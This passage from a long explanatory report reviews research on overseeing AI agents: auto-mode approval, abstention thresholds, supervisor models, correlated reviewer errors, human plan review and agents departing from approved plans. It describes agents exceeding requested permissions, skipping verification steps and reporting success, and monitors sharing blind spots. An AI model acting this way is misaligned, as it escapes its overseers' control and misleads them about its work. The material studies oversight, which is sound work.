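This is encouraging because it concerns real damage, but users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, since Anthropic's documentation recommends it for sensitive tasks. Auto mode users may also have differed in experience, or in how often they explicitly asked for dangerous things.

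Looking only at flagged sessions adds another problem. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of them with serious harm, and that the safety systems flagged all 60 in each group. If they flagged 950 manual sessions in total but 2,500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious, the shares would be:

- manual approval: 60 ÷ 950 ≈ 6.3%
- auto mode: 60 ÷ 2,500 = 2.4%

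The modes would be equally safe despite the gap. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out, since Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions in each group or how often its systems flagged each mode.

Evidence from outside these sessions also supports auto mode. In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did. It has also prevented some accidents at Anthropic. In one, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control.

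### Asking for help when candidates disagree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, propose a more exact rule for when to ask for help. Their planner suggests how a security team should recover from a cyberattack. It chooses each action as follows:

1. The model proposes N candidate actions.
2. For each candidate i, the model predicts Tᵢ, the time remaining after that action. In the experiments, time means the number of actions.
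3. Software measures how closely the predictions agree.
4. If agreement is above a threshold, the planner picks the candidate with the shortest predicted time.
5. Otherwise it abstains. It tests the candidate it would have picked in a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of the system, or asks a security expert.
6. The feedback goes into the model's input, and the model proposes new candidates.

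A human operator receives the finished plan as advice. The formula for agreement is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where T̄ is the average prediction, Σᵢ means adding up over all the candidates, and β is a positive number that sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. If all the predictions are equal, λ is 1. As they spread out, it falls towards 0. The planner acts only if λ is greater than the threshold γ.

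In one of the paper's examples, the candidates are to isolate a database server, block the attacker's address and update the firewall. The model predicts 10, 12 and 11 remaining actions. The average is 11, the squared differences add up to 2, and β is 0.9, so λ = exp(−0.9 × 2/3) ≈ 0.55. Raising the threshold makes the planner ask for help more often:

| Predictions | λ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
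|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1 | Act | Act | Act |
| 10, 10, 11 | 0.82 | Act | Act | Ask |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.55 | Act | Ask | Ask |
| 5, 60, 120 | About 0 | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Hammar and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 with three candidates. If the predictions are whole numbers, the planner acts only when all three predictions are identical, which is very cautious.

### What the guarantee covers

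The threshold comes from past mistakes. Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as any action that doesn't reduce the expected time remaining, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. This definition covers more than steps that rely on something nonexistent. Shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack would also count.

They collected n = 100 sets of candidates in which the planner's preferred action was hallucinated, and sorted the sets by λ from lowest to highest. They chose κ, the largest acceptable chance of acting on such a set. The threshold is the λ value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For κ = 0.05, this is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so they use the 96th value. For κ = 0.10, they would use the 91st value, which is lower or equal and would produce the same number of requests for help or fewer.

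The method guarantees that, when the preferred action is hallucinated, the planner acts on it with probability at most κ. This holds if the new set of candidates comes from the same distribution as the 100 old sets and all the sets are independent. The new λ is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands above the 96th value is 5 in 101, or just under 5%.

The guarantee is that the detection rate for hallucinated actions is at least 95%. It doesn't limit the false rejection rate, so a planner that always abstained would satisfy it. It also doesn't mean that at most 5% of the actions the planner takes are wrong. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and a new kind of attack could break that assumption.

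A second result limits the planner's regret, which is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best action. After K rounds of feedback, regret is at most C√(|A| K ln K), where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. This bound grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the model picks each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, given the information so far, and that feedback is a number that is correct on average. A real language model is unlikely to meet the first condition exactly, and the feedback in the experiments was written text rather than a number.

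Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents, using a small DeepSeek model that they had trained further. The planner needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The comparison is uneven because their planner had extra training and feedback. All the models are also now old.

Abstaining reduced the share of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%, which is useful but less than a 95% detection rate might suggest. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers a single set of candidates, whereas the planner tries again after each abstention and can eventually act on a mistake. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary, so about half would have wasted a person's time if one had been answering.

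### Supervisors that can replace one action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured whether an automated reviewer's intervention helps. Their agents handle refunds, cancellations and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor model reads the record so far and either lets the action proceed or replaces it. It can replace only one action per run, and it isn't told whether the run will fail.

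To score an intervention, the software restores the shop to its state just before the action the supervisor replaced. The agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rates is the supervisor's effect, so the supervisor gets no credit for a recovery the agent would have made anyway.

Five supervisors watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

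| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs | Effect on their success rate | Interventions in successful runs | Effect on their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
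| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0 |

The supervisors rarely broke a run that would have succeeded. Most of their unnecessary interventions replaced one refund or email with another, and the agent still finished the task. An unnecessary change to a live server could do more harm.

The supervisors were much better at stepping in than at fixing the problem. Even the best one rescued fewer than half of the failing runs. This matters less if the supervisor can call a person, because it then only has to flag the problem. If each intervention had been such a call, a person would have been called in on nearly every failing run.

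Still, these runs came from fairly weak agents that repeatedly failed the same tasks, and most real runs probably go well. If only 1% of runs were heading for failure and Gemini 3.8 Flash stepped in at the same rates, about one call in nine would be justified. (The estimate is rough, since it depends on two false alarms in 25 runs.)

Companies should also choose a supervisor carefully, because a model that is good at repairing failed runs afterwards may be less effective live. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing a run when Canale and Soulis showed it the whole record and told it that the run had failed. On the same 62 failures, its effect was 45.2 points after the fact but 30.6 live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could repeat its original mistake. The two best live supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at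 each check, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### When planner and reviewer share a blind spot

A separate reviewer can be useful even if it is a copy of the planner. In *ReplayRCA*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs but also one of the two best supervisors. This slightly eases the worry that a reviewer will miss the mistakes it would have made itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) may help explain the result. It found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if the errors came from someone else.

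Separate reviewers still aren't independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same errors if they were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. This is a reasonable concern about auto mode, which normally uses Claude models as both agent and reviewer.

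Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of flawed plans, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss a given flawed plan with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). If m is 20%, a flawed plan gets past both reviewers 4% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated and 8% of the time when the correlation is 0.25.

That correlation is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models that judged the same claims in writing, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Errors may overlap even more when one model judges another's work.

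Using different models reduces shared errors a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors but still had the shared blind spot. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must work out what their teammates know. In 9.0% of cases, copies of Claude Opus all misread a teammate who had received a hint, compared with 7.5% for a mix of four Claude models.

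One way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers is to ask both reviewers about a claim and its opposite, such as "the copy is complete" and "the copy is not complete". If both reviewers accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. But the method misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Repeating the question has a similar limit. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) studied models that write tests to find faults in code. Sometimes a test was wrong and failed correct code, and independently generating more tests to see whether they failed the same code didn't reliably expose the error.

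The agreement rule of Hammar and colleagues could fail this way too. Suppose a planner for the database move proposes three candidates, all of which delete the old server too early, and predicts two remaining actions after each. The three predictions are identical, so λ is 1 and the planner deletes the server without asking anyone.

A rule that requires human review whenever the stakes are high doesn't depend on the models flagging uncertainty. Anthropic recommends such review for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though it has a commercial interest in auto mode and ran much of the testing itself. In Claude Code, an ask rule for server deletions would pause the agent for approval even if neither the planner nor the reviewer flagged any uncertainty. The person would need to see the earlier steps, not just the deletion request.

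## Can people tell a flawed plan from a sound one?

Sending a plan to a person helps only if that person can recognise a bad one, whether they read every plan or only those an automated reviewer forwards. Approval rates can't show whether people can do this, but a few researchers have tested people on plans with known faults.

Results vary a lot. People did fairly well on small puzzles where the screen showed everything they needed to check a plan. In the experiment closest to everyday use, they distrusted flawed plans no more often than correct ones.

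### Six everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran that experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people from an online panel. The participants worked with a GPT-3.5-turbo assistant in a simulation where no real money moved. For each task, they saw a plan with numbered main steps and more detailed sub-steps. The assistant then turned each main step into a single action.

Three of the six starting plans were flawed:

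| Task | Starting plan | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Flawed | Both trades are in one main step, so the assistant makes only one of them |
| 2. Check a credit card debt, pay it, check upcoming bills | Flawed | No step looks up the full card number from its last five digits |
| 3. Book a TV repair and report the reservation number | Flawed | The last step matches none of the assistant's available actions |
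| 4. Set a weekday alarm and change Thursday's | Correct | |
| 5. Book flights from London to Amsterdam and back | Correct | |
| 6. Plan a week in Japan and find hotels | Correct | |

The last step in the plan for task 3, notifying the user, is hallucinated because the assistant has no action for it. In the example run, the assistant sent the repair request a second time instead.

He and colleagues varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant's actions while it worked. This made four groups: 63 people could do neither, 64 could only correct actions, 61 could only edit the plan, and 60 could do both.

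People with editing tools could rewrite a step, add one, delete one along with its sub-steps, or split a main step in two. They could also open a list of the assistant's available actions. People who could correct actions saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, comment on it or choose a different one.

At the planning stage, everyone answered whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. The researchers scored each plan's quality from 1 to 5. They called a person's trust "calibrated" if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. These are the shares of calibrated answers:

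| Task | Neither | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 11% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 (flawed) | 21% | 11% | 20% | 17% |
| 3 (flawed) | 10% | 3% | 10% | 7% |
| 4 (correct) | 94% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 (correct) | 87% | 84% | 90% | 82% |
| 6 (correct) | 81% | 81% | 85% | 75% |
| Average | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who trusted all six starting plans without reading them would also have scored 50%. He et al. expected editing to make people more critical, but it didn't improve the average. The only significant difference between people who could edit and those who couldn't was on task 4, where those who could edit did worse.

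### Distrust of flawed and correct plans

The two groups that couldn't edit plans provide the cleanest test, because everyone in them judged the same six plans. In the other groups, someone who spoiled a correct plan and then trusted it counted as wrong, so their results reflect editing as well as judgment. He and colleagues don't report how often people distrusted flawed plans and correct plans overall, so the calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their published figures.

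For a flawed plan, the calibrated share is the share of people who distrusted it. For a correct plan, the share who distrusted it is 100% minus the calibrated share. Multiplying by the group sizes and rounding to whole people gives:

| Task | Neither (63 people) | Correct actions only (64 people) | Total who distrusted the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 7 | 13 | 20 of 127 (15.7%) |
| 2 (flawed) | 13 | 7 | 20 of 127 (15.7%) |
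| 3 (flawed) | 6 | 2 | 8 of 127 (6.3%) |
| **All flawed plans** | 26 | 22 | **48 of 381 (12.6%)** |
| 4 (correct) | 4 | 2 | 6 of 127 (4.7%) |
| 5 (correct) | 8 | 10 | 18 of 127 (14.2%) |
| 6 (correct) | 12 | 12 | 24 of 127 (18.9%) |
| **All correct plans** | 24 | 24 | **48 of 381 (12.6%)** |

If distrusting a plan means rejecting it, participants would have rejected about 13% of the flawed plans (the detection rate) and about 13% of the sound ones (the false rejection rate). Rejecting one plan in eight at random would have worked just as well. The exact tie is a coincidence, and chance could hide a real difference of about five percentage points, but probably not a large one.

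People most often distrusted the plan for the trip to Japan, which was correct. It had the most details to keep track of, so people may have been reacting to its complexity. Some of the distrust of task 5 may have been sensible, because the user asks to fly tomorrow for a meeting next Wednesday, which a careful reader could suspect is a mistake. People were less suspicious of the hallucinated step in task 3 than of either of the other flaws.

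Across all four groups, trust had almost no correlation with plan quality (0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). It was more strongly related to perceived risk, as people tended to trust plans less when they thought the task was riskier (−0.29). All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should, if anything, have made participants trust them less.

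### How much weight the 13% can bear

An ordinary reader would not recognise some of these flaws. The currency plan mentions both trades in a sensible order, and a bank clerk could follow it easily. It fails only because this assistant takes one action per main step. Participants learned that rule in a tutorial, but overlooking it is quite different from overlooking a deletion in the wrong place.

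He and colleagues write that the assistant can't carry out the whole credit card task correctly without the full card number, yet they report correct results in 78% of cases when nobody intervened. Since the question was about the outcome, people had some reason to trust the credit card plan. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually picked the wrong itinerary, and only 6% of unassisted runs succeeded.

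Sorting the tasks by outcome avoids this problem. In the two groups that couldn't edit, people distrusted the plan in 52 of 381 cases (13.6%) on tasks 1, 3 and 6, which usually failed, and in 44 of 381 cases (11.5%) on tasks 2, 4 and 5, which usually succeeded. Distrust was slightly more common on the tasks that usually failed, but this would still be very poor oversight.

The participants also had little reason to try hard. They earned an extra five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and none of the money or appointments in the tasks were real. But the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, so the least attentive people aren't in these figures.

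GPT-3.5-turbo is also old, and a planner from late 2026 probably wouldn't write these three plans. The newer planner's remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, but its users may also have more practice at reading plans. The 13% catch rate may therefore not apply to an engineer reviewing a database move today. The more useful lesson is that people can be satisfied with a plan without knowing whether it is right.

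### Why editing helped one plan and damaged others

Reviewers can usually edit a plan as well as reject it. He and colleagues scored the plans again after people had edited them:

| Task | Starting quality | After editing (edit plan only) | After editing (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2 (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 (correct) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
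| 5 (correct) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 6 (correct) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Only the currency plan improved. Its flaw had an obvious fix, because the tutorial explained the rule about one action per step and the screen had a button for splitting a step. Even so, most people didn't fix it. To fix the credit card plan, people had to notice that a step was missing and write it themselves, with no button to prompt them.

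All three correct plans got worse. A plan that already scores 5 can't improve, so any edit that changes its score must lower it. The kind of edit probably mattered too. People deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, but the details included dates, times and account numbers that the assistant needed to act. Someone who deleted a sub-step as clutter could easily have removed one of these. The researchers don't trace each bad edit to its cause, so this explanation is only likely.

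Participants also had to edit without seeing what their changes would do. They could read the list of available actions, but they couldn't see which action each step would become. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, which seems a good idea for any plan review screen. Some participants asked for an undo button.

The effects on the results were mixed. This table shows how often the assistant produced a correct outcome:

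| Task | Neither | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3 (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 (correct) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5 (correct) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6 (correct) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan fixed some of the currency trades but introduced errors into some of the alarms. Correcting actions helped most with the trip to Japan, because people could change the itinerary when the assistant chose the wrong one. The group that could do both had the best average, but it was only two points better than that of the group that could do neither. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during the work brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning.

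People who could edit the plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They were less confident in their plans but no better at judging which ones to trust. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The damage from editing sound plans would matter more with a better planner. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 plans are flawed, and that a reviewer edits 13% of them without being able to tell which plans need it. The reviewer would edit about one flawed plan and 129 sound ones. Even if most edits to sound plans were harmless, the few harmful ones could easily outnumber the repairs.

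### Robot plans with explanations and revisions

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The 30 participants judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. They could see where everything started, where the balls had to end up, and each move in between. They earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting flawed ones.

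Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional planning program, and its plans were all correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct. Of these three, one presented the plan alone, one added an explanation, and one let the participant request a revision.

| Planner | Plans that were correct | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|
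| Conventional program | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a revision | 50% | 69% |

The share of flawed plans that people caught can also be estimated from the figures for the first two planners, though Chen and colleagues don't do this. All the conventional program's plans were correct, so 88% accuracy means that people wrongly rejected 12% of them. With GPT-4o alone, an accuracy of 76% means that the share of flawed plans rejected and the share of correct plans accepted average 76%. If people accepted every correct plan, they rejected 52% of the flawed ones, which is the lowest possible rate. If they wrongly rejected 12% of correct plans, as they did with the conventional program, they rejected about 64% of the flawed ones.

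This is far better than 13%, and the different tasks probably explain much of the gap. Participants could check a robot plan by following the robot from room to room, and everything they needed to know was on the screen. They also knew that their job was to accept or reject the plan, and half of the GPT-4o plans they saw were flawed. A database administrator has to check a plan against a server that the plan only partly describes, and may not have seen a bad plan for months.

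Explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 88%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.020). This offers only limited support for plan review because the explanations contained the answer. The researchers wrote them by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct and, if it wasn't, identified the problem, such as a ball that the robot never moved. People who had read the right answer still made the wrong judgement 12% of the time.

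An LLM planner's explanation of its own plan would be less reliable than a sound plan checker's verdict, because the model could fluently defend a mistake. He et al. point to fact-checking research in which convincing explanations led people to rely on a language model when it was wrong. The experiment with robot plans therefore supports showing reviewers the checker's verdict more than it supports asking the planner to explain its plan.

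To revise a plan, participants chose one of two lines in it, GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onwards, and participants judged the new version. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 76% for plans without revision, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Their average trust was higher after revision, at 4.45 out of 7 compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o alone, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

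Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have read revised plans less critically because they assumed the faults had already been fixed. If so, this habit is dangerous, because a revised plan can easily still be wrong, as Li and colleagues showed with railway puzzles.

### An early experiment with block-stacking

The oldest evidence comes from 2023, when LLM planners were too unreliable to trust. Valmeekam and colleagues asked people to write a plan for a block-stacking problem. Of 23 people who worked alone, 17 succeeded (74%). Another 22 received a suggested plan from a version of GPT-3, and 18 succeeded (82%). The groups were too small to show that the suggestions helped. Four people thought the suggestion they saw was correct, and two of them submitted it as their own plan.

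In a later version of the experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues used suggestions from GPT-4. They compared 48 people who had this help with 49 who didn't, and found no significant difference in success, time or mental effort. Three of the 48 accepted an incorrect suggestion, and two of them submitted it.

Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 people saw an incorrect suggestion, so their figures allow only a rough guess at the detection rate. GPT-4 solved only about a third of such problems at the time. If its suggestions here were typical, about 32 people saw a wrong one and roughly nine in ten of them noticed.

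Such a high rate would not be surprising under these conditions. The instructions warned people that the AI agent could make mistakes and recommended using pen and paper. Participants gained a dollar in bonus for each successful plan and lost 50 cents for each failed one. They also had to produce a plan themselves, which is more demanding than clicking "approve". But people who received suggestions took about as long as those who didn't. A reviewer who re-solves the whole problem to check a plan may be accurate, but gets little benefit from the planner.

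### Newer plans and expert reviewers

No published experiment seems to test whether experts can find known flaws in plans from any of the strongest planners of 2026. Such a study would be very useful because companies rely on such experts to review plans for high-stakes work. Each of the newer studies covers only part of this gap.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested 214 people on plans for writing tasks. GPT-4o wrote the plans and a draft based on each one. The researchers gave three of the five plans a believable flaw:

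- The analysis of some product reviews had a wrong step.
- The reorganisation of council minutes lacked a necessary step.
- The summary of a news article had irrelevant steps.

Participants read the plan and the draft and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for any mention of the flaw. Participants were generally less accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, meaning they missed real flaws more often than they reported flaws that weren't there.

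The study mainly tested whether a question could make people think harder before their final verdict. One question asked what the AI had assumed when it wrote a particular step. Another asked what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. People who answered the question about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest flawed plans. They did significantly better than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly better than people who answered no question.

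Even this result is uncertain, because Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, the question about assumptions was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no question (an odds ratio of 0.45), and flawed plans were easier to judge than sound ones. They don't reconcile the two sets of results. It would be premature for a company to add the question to its approval screen and expect fewer mistakes. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their opinion isn't much of a guide either.

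Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners who review agents' plans at work, most of them at large companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another skipped a section and said that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

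That can be a reasonable way to divide time when the agent is only editing code, but not when its plan includes deleting a server.

Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that lets people challenge a plan's assumptions, edit its parts and add tests that the finished work must pass. In a comparison with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers using the tool made more comments about how the software should behave and how to verify it. They also felt more in control and took longer. The change in what people pay attention to is promising, but feeling more in control isn't evidence that they catch more flaws.

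The closest test of experts with known errors used ratings rather than plans. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts noticed 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Given one wrong rating and one correct rating, they would agree less with the wrong one 77% of the time. On the same measure, people in the two groups that couldn't edit plans in the six everyday tasks scored 50%, which is no better than chance.

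Expertise may therefore help, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The experts still missed nearly half of even the largest errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings, though they often seemed to recognise a bad rating. Plan reviewers could similarly feel uneasy about a step but approve the plan anyway.

### Which flaws people notice

The practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its plan would work. People know what they asked for, so this check should reveal missing requirements and choices they don't like. Participants in the Magentic-UI study did edit plans to suit their preferences. But neither study has a count of the missing requirements people overlooked, so the claim that people are good at finding them rests only on what participants said and did.

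Reading a plan this way doesn't help much with a step that fails because of an earlier step, or with one that relies on something that doesn't exist. The flawed plans for the six everyday tasks mostly covered what the user had asked for. Their faults concerned what the assistant needed to know or could do, and few people noticed them. The robot experiment shows that people can find errors of this kind when the plan is short and the starting state is in front of them. But Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for impossible moves and missed goals, and Ghosh and colleagues caution that they didn't design their study to compare types of error.

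A tidy presentation can also mislead people, and LLM planners are very good at producing numbered lists that look reasonable. Sharma et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which people treated fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed finished work accepted wrong results because the steps seemed reasonable.

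People may not know which plans are useful to them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), participants chose the plan they thought would help them solve a problem, then worked from one selected at random. They did about equally well whether or not they got the plan they had chosen. Although these were plans for people to follow, the result is another reason not to treat a user's approval as a measure of a plan's quality.

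Applied to the database move, the evidence suggests roughly this pattern. The last column is a judgement based on these studies, since nobody has tested reviewers on this plan:

| Flaw | What the reviewer needs in order to notice it | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| The plan moves the wrong database | Knowledge of what they asked for | Good |
| The payroll program still needs the old server | Knowledge of the payroll program | Good for someone who knows, otherwise almost none |
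| The deletion comes before the copying | A record of where the data is after each step | Fair if the plan is short and the reviewer traces it |
| The backup tool has no "--shrink" option | The tool's help text | Poor unless the text is beside the step |

The payroll problem is hard to solve with a better screen. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan made impossible by a network restriction that another team had recorded deep in its documentation. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". For plans like these, choosing a reviewer who knows the constraints may matter more than asking the usual reviewer to read more carefully.

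## Does an approved plan show what the agent will do?

Even a reviewer who could spot every flawed plan would be judging work the agent hasn't done yet. Supporters of plan review expect the plan to predict that work well. Sceptics reply that the agent may not follow the plan, or may follow it and still make serious mistakes. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually picked the wrong itinerary.

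The corrected database plan has the same weakness. Its steps are to back up the data, copy it across, compare the copy with the original, and delete the old server. After a reviewer approves the plan, the agent could skip the comparison, or compare the wrong folder and report success. The company could then lose data even though the reviewer was right to approve it.

### Developers who check the plan instead of the code

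Some experienced developers treat the plan as a reliable account of the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, speaking with each for about an hour in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. All but one used agents several times a week. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

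The developers rarely watched agents work. When they reviewed the results, they relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did;
- assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests;
- expecting a quick look to reveal any problems;
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know themselves.

Five developers described relying on the plan. One reads the plan, objects to anything they don't like, and doesn't "care what it does in between". Another settles the requirements, the technical design and a full list of tasks before the agent writes any code, so that the model can "blindly follow" the list. Yet this developer had also seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. A detailed plan is a sensible response, but it helps only if the agent keeps following it.

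These shortcuts are understandable because a plan takes minutes to read, while the code may be long and unfamiliar and must be reread after every correction. These developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which leave less room for surprises. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they didn't measure how many mistakes developers missed by taking them. One developer didn't take them, and reads and approves every line of serious work because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code behaves.

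### How often agents depart from their plans

No published study seems to measure how often agents depart from plans a person has approved. The closest evidence comes from studies of agents that wrote their own plans or received standard ones.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, agents wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in their input. A program checked whether they had carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the kind of task, they did so in 12% to 68% of runs. Longer plans fared much worse, as these results for the model Qwen3.6-35B show:

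| Kind of task | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Fixing code (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |

Some decline is inevitable as plans get longer. An agent with a 95% chance of following each step would complete 81% of four-step plans as written (0.95⁴) but only 60% of ten-step plans (0.95¹⁰). The declines in the table are steeper than that.

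One missing step counted as a failure in this test, and the program could overlook a step that the agent carried out in an unusual way. The three models were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, a developer who reads a ten-step plan instead of the code is relying on the agent to carry out every step, which these agents seldom did.

With software that makes the agent follow its plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on code. The best design for household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result, which probably explains part of the gain. Trying several plans isn't safe when one of them could do something that can't be undone, such as deleting a server.

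Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, looked at which steps agents skip or move. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four older models. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix. They scored each run's compliance as

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

where

- PPC is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run;
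- POC is the share that appear in the right relative order;
- PPF is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

Suppose the database agent backs up, copies and deletes, but skips the comparison. PPC and POC are both 3/4 and PPF is 1, so the score is (0.75 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.83. The score is fairly high even though the agent skipped the step that protects the data.

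Agents running on three of the four models tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. GPT-5 mini did this mostly on easy problems, where the bug report often contained enough information to find the fault. When the plan put the fix before the test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that models revert to patterns learned in training, and that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the input. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models.

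Some departures from the plan were useful. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Chance explains many of these, but in other cases the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then waste effort trying to pass it. If the comparison fails, a reviewer would want the database agent to stop and explain the change of plan rather than continue to the deletion just because it is the next step.

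Users do complain about unwanted departures from plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of agent failures on Reddit. Of these, 763 (11.5%) concerned "execution deviation", which includes departures from plans the user had agreed to. People are more likely to post about frustrating experiences, so these figures don't show how often departures happen. Separately, 73 experienced users in the study judged the most severe kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

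### What people miss in an agent's record

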